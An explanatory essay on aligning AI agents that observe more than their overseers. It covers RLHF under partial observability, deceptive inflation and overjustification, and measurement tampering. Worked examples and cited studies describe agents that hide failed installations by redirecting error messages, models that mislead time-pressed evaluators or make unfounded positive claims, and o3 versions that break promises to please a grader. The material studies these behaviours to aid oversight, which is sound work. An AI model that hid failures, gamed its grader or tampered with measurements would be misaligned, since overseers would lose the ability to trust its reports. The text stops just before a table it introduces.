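# Aligning AI agents that observe and measure more than people can

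## What some AI agents can observe that people cannot

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in observations and chooses actions to carry out a task. Software that flies a drone through a building is an agent, and so is a language model that searches a database, runs its own code and files a report. Alignment is the effort to make an agent's behaviour fit what the people responsible for it want. An agent whose behaviour does not fit is misaligned, and even a very capable agent can be misaligned. For example, a drone that maps a building perfectly but breaks the light fittings is misaligned with an owner who wanted the fittings left alone.

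Most alignment methods depend on an overseer, a person or a system acting for people, who looks at what the agent does and judges, corrects or stops it. Oversight works less well when agents have sensors that people lack, read more data than anyone could, or infer quantities that nobody has seen.

### States, observations and rewards

The state of the world is everything that is true of the agent's surroundings at a given moment, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An observation is the part of the state that reaches a particular person or agent through eyes, instruments or a data feed. Every person and agent sees only some of the state, which researchers call partial observability. A latent variable is a quantity that a particular person or agent cannot observe directly and can at most infer.

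A variable can therefore be latent for one party and observable for another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms formally, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and from pieces of information to the decisions that can draw on them. A variable is observable at a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. In the paper's running example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. No instrument measures sunshine, so it is latent for both the AI and its developers, but both can guess at it because it affects the measurements.

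The agent and the overseer have an information asymmetry when they know different things about the same state. Private information is what only one of them has observed, and the overseer can have it as well as the agent.

Training pushes an agent to increase a number called the reward. The return is the total reward over a whole course of events. If a drone earns 1 point for each room it maps and loses 10 for each collision, a flight with twelve rooms and one collision has a return of 2. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge or compare samples of the agent's behaviour, and a separate model learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions serve as the reward, in place of a written scoring rule. An overseer who missed the collision would rate the same flight as if its return were 12.

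Friedl and colleagues state that developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on a variable that is latent for them. Developers can give the weather reporter 1 point for a correct answer about temperature and 0 for a wrong one, because the temperature is in the report. They cannot score an answer about sunshine this way because they have nothing to check it against.

An AI agent can know more than its overseer because it has sensors the overseer lacks, reads more data, has longer experience, or draws better inferences from data they both have. A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. For example, sending the overseer a copy of the agent's data feed helps only if the overseer can read it.

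### Extra sensors

Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers first inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so at that stage Neptune was latent for all of them. In September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle turned a telescope on the predicted region, saw the planet, and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Friedl and colleagues represent the telescope as one extra arrow into Galle's decision. The telescope did not improve Galle's mathematics, but it gave him an observation that other astronomers could obtain only by looking through a telescope themselves or by taking his word.

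The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has created a research area on giving AI its own sensing instruments. Donoghue (2026), in *Extending Our Perception*, observes that present AI draws mostly on human language and photographs, and proposes "Hypersensory Intelligence", in which engineers design AI and dynamic sensor systems together to reveal patterns that neither people nor machines can now detect. The intended uses are in health, scientific discovery and agriculture. In August 2026 ARIA moved the area into a wider one on nature-inspired computation and kept its full remit. These are still only aims, but if they are achieved, they will produce agents whose basic evidence no person can perceive unaided.

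### More data than a person can read

AI agents can observe things that people cannot, even without a new instrument, when there is more existing data than people can look at. For example, biologists keep databases of DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats, and these databases double in size every four years, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. Conventional software can sort the sequences only by features that somebody chose beforehand, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to look for. An expert who reads the sequences can catch such oddities, but the amount that experts can read does not grow as fast as the databases.

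Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude agents search 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. A person would need sixty years to look at each cluster for one second, day and night. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents had found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis.

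An agent noticed a run of repeating DNA units, each about 200 nucleotides long, beside one of the genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic has not established what the new system does.

A biologist can easily confirm part of this finding by opening the sequence and looking at the repeats an agent pointed to. Confirming that the agents overlooked nothing better among the 200,000 genes they set aside is much harder, because someone would have to repeat the reading. A reviewer also cannot follow all of the agents' work. The 950 agents spent 21 hours each, or 19,950 hours in total, which would take one person ten years of full-time reading at the agents' pace.

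People may also be unable to tell how an agent came to make a discovery, as a dispute over credit showed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN he thought it more plausible that human direction and prior knowledge had played a larger part in the search than the announcement implied. Yoon and colleagues cite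 session transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The repeats are real on all of these accounts, but an outsider can't learn from them how Claude came to look there, and has to rely on whoever holds the records.

### Longer experience and better inference

An agent may also have learned from a longer history than any person could live through or review. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that one weather model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a record of close to 5,000 past storms. A forecaster who followed 15 storms a year for 30 years would have seen 450.

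Better inference is harder to notice than the other advantages because the agent and its overseer can have exactly the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams data from a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to a person on the ground. The true sizes and shapes of the objects around the drone are latent for both the person and the drone, since both have only the sensor readings. But the LiDAR feed is a mass of points that the person cannot interpret, while the drone can use it to make good estimates of shape and distance.

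In the weather reporter example, suppose that sunny and overcast days are equally common, and that temperatures average 13°C on sunny days and 7°C on overcast ones, with a standard deviation of 4°C on both. A reading of 15°C is then about 6.5 times as likely on a sunny day as on an overcast one, so an agent that has learned these patterns can put the probability of sunshine at 87%. If a dry rain gauge is also three times as likely on a sunny day, and rain and temperature are otherwise unrelated, a dry gauge raises the probability to 95%. An overseer who has the same report but has never learned how temperature and rain relate to sunshine would still put the probability at 50%.

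Hurricane forecasting combines long experience with better inference, and AI's advantage there is publicly documented. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in early October 2026, conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). The meteorologist Michael Lowry had already published figures for the season in which the model beat even the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*,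 2026).

DeepMind's model has no observations of the storm that people lack. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, points out that even the best observing systems give only a partial picture of a hurricane at any one time, and physics-based models start from satellite and aircraft measurements of the same atmosphere. DeepMind's model also uses a coarser grid than they do, with cells 28 kilometres wide, which ETV Bharat describes as around 100 times coarser than traditional high-resolution models. Scientists only partly understand why it does so well. In the story KJZZ carried, Lowry says that forecasters do not know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong.

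Forecasters still have good reason to use DeepMind's model, and they do. Within days of a forecast, anyone can compare it with what the storm did and measure the error. The record of these errors shows forecasters how far to rely on the model for different kinds of prediction. For example, the Hurricane Center's own blend of several models predicted the strength of Isaias better than DeepMind's did. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations division, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists have to decide which to believe. A forecasting model is an agent only in a limited sense, since it takes no action beyond issuing a forecast, but Friedl and colleagues note that their results cover such systems too.

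### Where people still see better

These abilities do not make AI systems better observers in general. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find trivial, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

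Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they kept a starting question only if at least one of five trial models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Their test therefore cannot measure how common such weak spots are in ordinary use, and the 73% depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. The weakness itself seems real, however, because *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent failures on 2,876 visual questions that its developers chose for being easy for people.

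An overseer should therefore compare what the agent and a person can observe one variable at a time. A language model that can spot an odd repeat in a viral genome may miscount the mugs in a photograph, and a person looking at the same screen then knows something about the mugs that the model doesn't. The overseer should not trust the agent on photographs because it was reliable on DNA, and an overseer who defers to the agent on everything will discard human observations that the agent needed.

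### Why an observation is harder to check than an argument

Supervising an agent that observes more than its overseer differs from supervising one that is only cleverer, because the overseer has different ways to deal with the gap. An overseer can examine the premises of a clever argument and each of its steps. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which passed formal verification, meaning that a computer program confirmed that each step follows from the ones before. People can establish that such a proof holds without having the talent to find it. If the proof is too long for one person to check, several people can divide it, or a machine can check it.

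An observation has no steps for an overseer to check. If a drone reports that the space behind a wall is clear, and only the drone has a sensor that reaches there, the overseer can judge the report only by how reliable the drone is. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that something blocks the space. If the drone reports correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the space is blocked, a report of "clear" lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If training has instead produced a drone that reports "clear" whatever its sensors register, the chance stays at 20%. The overseer cannot tell from the report alone which kind of drone sent it.

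People can check an agent's observation more easily if they have another way to establish the same fact. Other astronomers could look through telescopes, hurricanes make landfall, and biologists can test an enzyme in the laboratory. These methods differ greatly in cost and delay, and some questions have none. The LiDAR feed is an intermediate case because the person has the data and could in principle learn to read them or have a second, independent program do so. Long arguments can also be impractical to check, so the contrast between checking arguments and checking observations is less sharp than the examples of a proof and a hidden room suggest. Still, more effort or more checkers will eventually get an overseer through a long argument, whereas effort alone cannot supply a measurement that nobody else took.

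When an agent has private information, even a careful overseer can correct it wrongly. In a variation on the weather example, Friedl and colleagues suppose that the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and that the agent learns of this. A capable agent whose reward depends on the actual weather will ignore the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. An overseer who has the report but doesn't know about the jam would mark this better answer wrong.

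### The decisions an overseer faces

Suppose a company sends a drone with a laser scanner to inspect a warehouse, and the laser data show a roof beam sagging too slightly for anyone to notice on camera. The company has to decide how people should rate the drone's flights when they can judge only what they see. It could instead base the reward on measurements, such as readings from a strain gauge on the beam, but it would then have to watch for measurement tampering, in which the agent makes the readings look good without achieving the outcome they are meant to track.

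If the company wants to ask the drone questions, it needs to know what correct feedback in training can ensure, because Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The company has to choose a method for getting the drone to report what it considers most probable, and give its inspectors a way to check a sag they could never have found themselves. Someone must also decide when the drone may close an aisle on its own, when it should ask, and when it should stop.

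The sensors that detect the beam also detect the warehouse staff, so the company needs limits on what the drone may infer about the staff and what it may withhold from them. After ten thousand flights, the drone will have more experience than any inspector can review, so the company must also plan how people will keep correcting it.

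## Training an agent on feedback from people who see only part

People who rate the warehouse drone's flights will sometimes miss a collision, and RLHF then pushes the drone towards whatever earned the mistaken score.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what an agent learns from feedback from people who see only part of what happens. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world, but the evaluator who gives the feedback sees only partial observations of it.

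### What RLHF learns from comparisons

In the usual form of RLHF, an evaluator compares two courses of events and picks the better one. Let s stand for a course of events, meaning the sequence of states that the world passes through, and G(s) for its return. A common assumption is that the evaluator prefers s to another course of events s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

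The positive number β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better option. If β is 1, the evaluator picks the course of events with the higher return 73% of the time when the difference is 1 point, and 95% of the time when it is 3 points. With enough comparisons, a learner can use these percentages to calculate the difference in return between any two courses of events. The absolute level stays unknown, but adding the same constant to every return does not change which behaviour is best. An evaluator who sees everything therefore gives enough information to identify the best behaviour.

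An evaluator with a partial view sees only some observations o, such as a video or a log file. Lang and colleagues represent the evaluator's interpretation of o as a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced o. The evaluator values o at the average return under those probabilities, written (B·G)(o). For example, if an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a video shows a flight worth 12 and a 20% chance that it shows one worth 2, the evaluator values the video at 10.

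The choice rule stays the same, with these averages in place of the true returns. Ordinary RLHF ignores the change and treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. Suppose that observations are deterministic, so that a course of events s always produces the same observations O(s). RLHF then learns the return

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

up to a constant, and trains the agent to make the average of G_obs as high as possible. Two courses of events that look alike have the same learned return, however much their true returns differ. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

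Evaluators cannot always avoid the problem by giving different feedback. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take action a, b or c. Action c is the best, but it occasionally fails and has the same result as a. When c succeeds, its result looks exactly like b's. If evaluators prefer how b's result looks, the agent learns to choose b, which produces that appearance every time. If they prefer how a's result looks, it learns to choose a. No preference between the two appearances makes c the agent's top choice.

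The one exception is an evaluator who already knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. That evaluator's feedback would be right on average even without watching the agent. This case is unrealistic because evaluators lack such knowledge, which is why they watch agents.

### A constructed example: hiding a failed installation

In a constructed example that uses values from a case Lang and colleagues analyse, an agent tries to install software on a user's computer, and the evaluator reads only the log. A failed installation that shows up in the log has a return of −5. If the agent redirects the error message away from the log, the return is −6, because the user dislikes hidden failures even more. Leaving the system untouched has a return of 0. A hidden failure and an untouched system both produce an empty log.

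Let p be the probability that an evaluator who sees an empty log assigns to a hidden failure. The evaluator values that log at p × (−6) + (1 − p) × 0, or −6p, and correctly values a visible failure at −5. Training therefore favours hiding a failure over showing it whenever −6p is greater than −5, that is, whenever the evaluator thinks the chance that an empty log conceals a failure is below 5/6, or about 83%.

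When p is 25%, the evaluator values the empty log at −1.5. If β is 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 97% of the time, compared with 27% for an evaluator who could see both failures.

Making evaluators more suspicious removes the incentive to hide a failed installation, but it also penalizes agents that were right not to attempt one. When p is 90%, evaluators rate an empty log −5.4, which is lower than their rating for a visible failure. An agent that sensibly left the system alone produces the same empty log, so they also rate it below an agent that tried the installation and visibly failed.

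### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no such excess. With p at 25%, the hidden failure has a G_obs of −1.5 and a G of −6, so its overestimation error is 4.5. The untouched system has an underestimation error of 1.5.

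A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and each of the two errors has an average over everything that might happen when the agent follows that policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and average learned return are both higher. The agent then looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

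A policy shows overjustification, relative to a reference policy, if both its average underestimation error and its average true return are lower. The evaluator underrates the agent less, but the agent gives up too much true return to achieve this. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

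The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. If one policy maximises only the true return and another, the kind RLHF selects for, maximises only the learned return, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof starts from the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, which equals G_obs − G for any course of events because at least one of the errors is always zero. The same holds for a policy's averages. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher average G_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower average G is overjustification.

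The theorem holds for any belief B because the proof never uses what the evaluator believes. The theorem does not estimate how much true return an agent will lose, and it does not imply that RLHF always goes wrong. If the evaluator's beliefs make the truly best policy look best, RLHF selects that policy.

The paper's full version of the installation case shows deceptive inflation in a whole policy. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips, which is worth 10 more if it works. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time and the evaluator thinks a log with no mention of CUDA is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the agent tries openly, its average return is 3.5, and the evaluator's average estimate is also 3.5. If it suppresses error messages, its average return is only 3 but the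 evaluator's average estimate is 4.5, so RLHF selects the policy that suppresses them.

If the attempt succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should install the drivers and stop. Ordinary RLHF cannot find this policy, however suspicious the evaluators are, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log. If the agent instead tries with errors suppressed, it produces that log only when the attempt fails, and otherwise gets the high rating for a visible success.

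### When success leaves no trace

In another of the paper's cases, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can go on to install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default the log records only errors, so it doesn't show a successful installation. The agent can request a detailed log that does, but the user finds the long output annoying. Counting only what happens after Python is installed, a success is worth 5 points, or 4 with the detailed log, and a failure is worth −1. If half of all attempts succeed, the average return is 2 for installing with the default log, 1.5 for installing with the detailed log, and 0 for skipping NumPy.

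An evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy cannot tell a quiet success from no attempt. If the evaluator thinks a quiet success is only 10% likely, silence is rated 0.5 and the agent does better with the detailed log. Choosing that log is overjustification, because the agent gives up half a point of true return to prove that it did the work. At 90%, silence is rated 4.5, and the agent can get this rating by doing nothing. Silence is rated higher than the detailed log once the probability passes 30%.

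Ordinary RLHF never selects quiet installation, even though it is the best policy. To evaluators, a successful quiet installation looks the same as skipping the job and a failed one looks worse, so skipping always seems better. Training produces an agent that does nothing if evaluators are more trusting, and one that fills the log with proof of its work if they are less trusting.

### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

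The obvious fix is to give the learning system the evaluator's beliefs. The system then treats the evaluator's choices as judgements of an average over possible events and looks for a return function G that would explain them. Lang and colleagues tested this on both installation cases with a simulated evaluator. They trained two reward models on the choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct courses of events, one in the ordinary way and one using the evaluator's actual beliefs, and then computed the best policy under each.

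| Task, and how often it succeeds | What the evaluator infers from silence | Choice under ordinary RLHF | Choice when RLHF uses the beliefs | Truly best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Try with errors hidden | Try with errors hidden | Try openly |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Try openly | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Skip it | Install quietly | Install quietly |
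| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Install with detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong choice in all four settings, and the corrected version did in one. The settings are tiny and include no language model or human evaluator, so the results show that the correction can work but not how often it would.

Theorem 5.2 explains why it failed in the first setting. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, feedback identifies the return function only up to a constant and a set of changes that the paper calls the ambiguity. A change belongs to the ambiguity if it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every set of observations, so that no choice would reveal it, and if some assignment of rewards to states could produce it. In the paper's notation this set is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns rewards for states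 into returns.

In the CUDA case, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the feedback, but so does 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without. A system that infers the second pair of values will train the agent to suppress errors, even though it has modelled the evaluator perfectly. The same ambiguity remains in the CUDA setting with a 10% chance of success, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck. They also construct a case in which a return function that fits all the feedback leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

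The NumPy case has no ambiguity because other logs, which the evaluator can read without doubt, determine the value of stopping after Python. If silence is worth 0.5, stopping is worth 0, and the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of 10%, then a quiet success must be worth 5.

This calculation needs the right probability. Theorem 5.4 shows that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionately small error in the inferred returns, though the constant of proportionality can be large. If the system assumes 13% where the evaluator's real figure is 10%, it infers that a quiet success is worth about 3.8. The average return from quiet installation then appears to be about 1.4, below the 1.5 for the detailed log, so overjustification recurs. In this example the mistake lowers the average return by only half a point, but it is easy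 to be wrong by three percentage points about somebody's private beliefs.

Nobody has a table of an evaluator's beliefs, and these beliefs differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues doubt that people even have such beliefs about complex settings, since nobody assigns probabilities to every sequence of states a computer might pass through. They mention ways to depend less on a model of the evaluator's beliefs, such as combining partial observations, which are easy to collect, with some full ones, which take more effort, or asking the agent about what the evaluator missed.

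### Modelling beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, the few properties of an event that a person cares about. The return is then the sum of how strongly each feature is present, weighted by how much the person likes or dislikes it. The paper starts from an early RLHF experiment with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the behavior. A learning system with an accurate model of what the evaluators believed could have credited their approval to grasping.

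Suppose an evaluator scores flights by the drone that earns 1 point for each room and loses 10 for each collision. The evaluator gives 12 to a flight that seems to have covered twelve rooms without a collision, and 0 to one that seems to have covered ten rooms with one collision. A system that knows what the evaluator believed about both flights can work out that a room is worth 1 and a collision −10. If the first flight did hit something the evaluator didn't see, the system can lower its value from 12 to 2.

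Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. They prove that a model is complete if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations can reproduce every combination of features that can really occur. The beliefs can be wrong about particular events as long as the system knows what the evaluator believes. But if no evaluator ever believes that a collision has happened, the system cannot learn from feedback how much people mind collisions.

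They also show that the system can use a different list of features from the person's if a linear map converts its features into the person's and agrees with what the person believes about each observation. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and it still requires finding out what evaluators believe.

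Feedback can be wrong even when the evaluator has seen the whole interaction. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues count only what happens during the interaction, whereas a user may act on an answer and suffer for it later. It proposes hindsight simulation, in which feedback takes simulated later consequences into account. This could help with advice that sounds good but turns out badly, provided the simulation includes whatever the adviser left out.

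### Evidence from language models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The evaluators had all the relevant material but little time. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer a model gave about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Wen and colleagues compared the models' outputs before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task.

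After RLHF, evaluators approved of more outputs, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task with one reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote and were harder to read than programs from before RLHF.

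These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the RLHF set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The programming reward looks fragile even as Wen and colleagues describe it, because a program earned full marks for passing the two simplest tests of its problem. Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

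*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses a different test and finds a large effect. It measures how often an AI assistant makes an explicitly positive claim about something when the truth is negative or unknown. RLHF raised the rate from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. The paper concludes that RLHF amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown. That is correct in percentage points (an increase of 64, against 56), but the rate for negative truths grew by a larger factor. Both increases are what one would expect if positive claims earned approval and nobody checked them.

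Newer work examines what a model has learned to aim for. A model that pursues its developers' goal behaves the same as one that pursues its grader's approval, as long as the grader approves of what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores it in training. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies' behaviour follows the grader's preferences.

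The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run without safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and can then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

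Promises and honesty could be a special case, so the researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, company leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

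This experiment makes the warning of Theorem 4.5 more serious, though it does not test the theorem, because it never varies how much the grader can see. An agent that learned to suppress errors only because doing so earned reward might do so in only one kind of task. But a model that works out what its grader approves of can also look for what the grader will miss in new tasks. The main limits are that the trend comes from one training run, that most of the tasks were short programming problems, and that training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

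### How an overseer would notice

To detect deceptive inflation, someone can inspect a random sample of the agent's work in full and compare the results with the ordinary ratings. In the CUDA example with even odds, when the agent switches from showing errors to hiding them, the average rating rises from 3.5 to 4.5, while the average on full inspection falls from 3.5 to 3. Other signs are errors that vanish from the logs without any increase in working installations, and new commands that redirect or filter output. A gap between ratings and inspection results is stronger evidence if it widens during training while the inspected results get worse. A gap alone is not enough, because Lang and colleagues construct cases in which even the best possible action looks better than it is. The sample has to be small because full inspection is expensive, which *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side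 Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives as the reason evaluators have to rely on partial evidence.

The same inspection can miss overjustification. The agent that installs NumPy with a detailed log averages 1.5 both in the ratings and on full inspection, so the evaluator's ratings are accurate. The overseer has to look for signs that the agent is sacrificing performance to make its work visible, such as reports that keep getting longer or avoidance of useful work that leaves no trace. A direct test is to have an agent do some of the same tasks without the extra reporting and inspect both sets of results. In this example, the agent would average 2 without the detailed log.

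To detect ambiguity, developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons and check whether they assign the same rewards to events that evaluators cannot tell apart. One model might assign 10 to both kinds of CUDA success, while another assigns 20 to one and 0 to the other and predicts every human choice equally well. The evaluators then need an observation that distinguishes the two events, such as a record of the commands the agent ran, because more comparisons of the same logs will not show which model is right.

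A reward-seeking model may reason openly about its grader or search for the grading script. Some do neither, so developers also need to test whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues did. A large shift is good evidence of reward-seeking on the tasks tested. Finding no shift is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers had to revise the documents and training they used to alter beliefs many times before the method worked reliably, and a more capable model might recognise that someone had altered its beliefs.

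## Rewarding an agent by measurements and detecting tampering

If the warehouse company rewards its drone whenever the drone's estimate of the beam's sag matches a strain gauge reading, no inspector has to interpret the laser data, and the drone gains nothing by making a flight look good to a person. But the estimate can match the reading because it is right or because something has disturbed the gauge, and the drone gets the same reward in both cases.

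### Rewards that come from consequences

David Silver, a central contributor to Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want agents to learn mainly from measured results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human feedback limits what an agent can learn. An expert usually rates a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If the advice is better than the expert realises, the rating is too low and training steers the agent away from that advice.

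One proposal is to give agents grounded rewards, which depend on what happens after the agent acts. A health agent's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. An agent that designs materials could be rewarded according to their strength, as measured by a simulator.

People can also supply grounded rewards, in Silver and Sutton's sense, by reporting the consequences of an action. Someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who approves the recipe is prejudging the cake and has to guess. This works only for consequences that people can perceive, which excludes the cake's effect on the eater's cholesterol.

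Grounded rewards are most reliable when the measurement and the outcome are nearly the same thing. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof that passes is correct. A step counter measures fitness much less directly. It registers a device's movement, which usually but not always means the user is walking, and walking usually but not always improves fitness.

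### Adjusting the reward to the user

One fixed measurement would not suit a general assistant, because its users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that changes with the user's goal. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number, the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts how the network selects and combines the measurements.

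In a simple version, let m₁, …, mₖ be the measurements and w₁, …, wₖ the weights on them. The reward is

R = w₁m₁ + … + wₖmₖ.

At the lower level, the agent learns a policy that maximizes the return from R. At the upper level, the system searches for the weights whose resulting policy gets the best feedback from the user. The lower level can learn from a constant stream of readings, while the upper level needs only occasional feedback from a person. The scheme is attractive because it lets a small amount of human data guide a large amount of learning.

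In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say human feedback can also be seen as the agent's one overall reward, and the weighted measurements as a means of increasing it. On that reading, any way of raising the user's feedback would count as success, including misleading the user, which RLHF can also reward.

### A constructed example: the fitness coach

Suppose a coaching agent's daily reward is

0.5 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep / 8).

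With good coaching, the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps 7 hours, and the agent earns about 0.84. On another day, the user walks 4,000 steps and sleeps 6 hours, but the corrupted step counter shows 20,000 steps. The agent earns about 1.38, when the true step count would have given it 0.58.

Training depends only on the readings, so it reinforces whatever the agent did before the second day. If one of the agent's actions happens to cause false readings, training makes that action more common, even if the agent did not plan to cause them.

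The user can complain, and the system can change the reward. The table shows what some changes would do.

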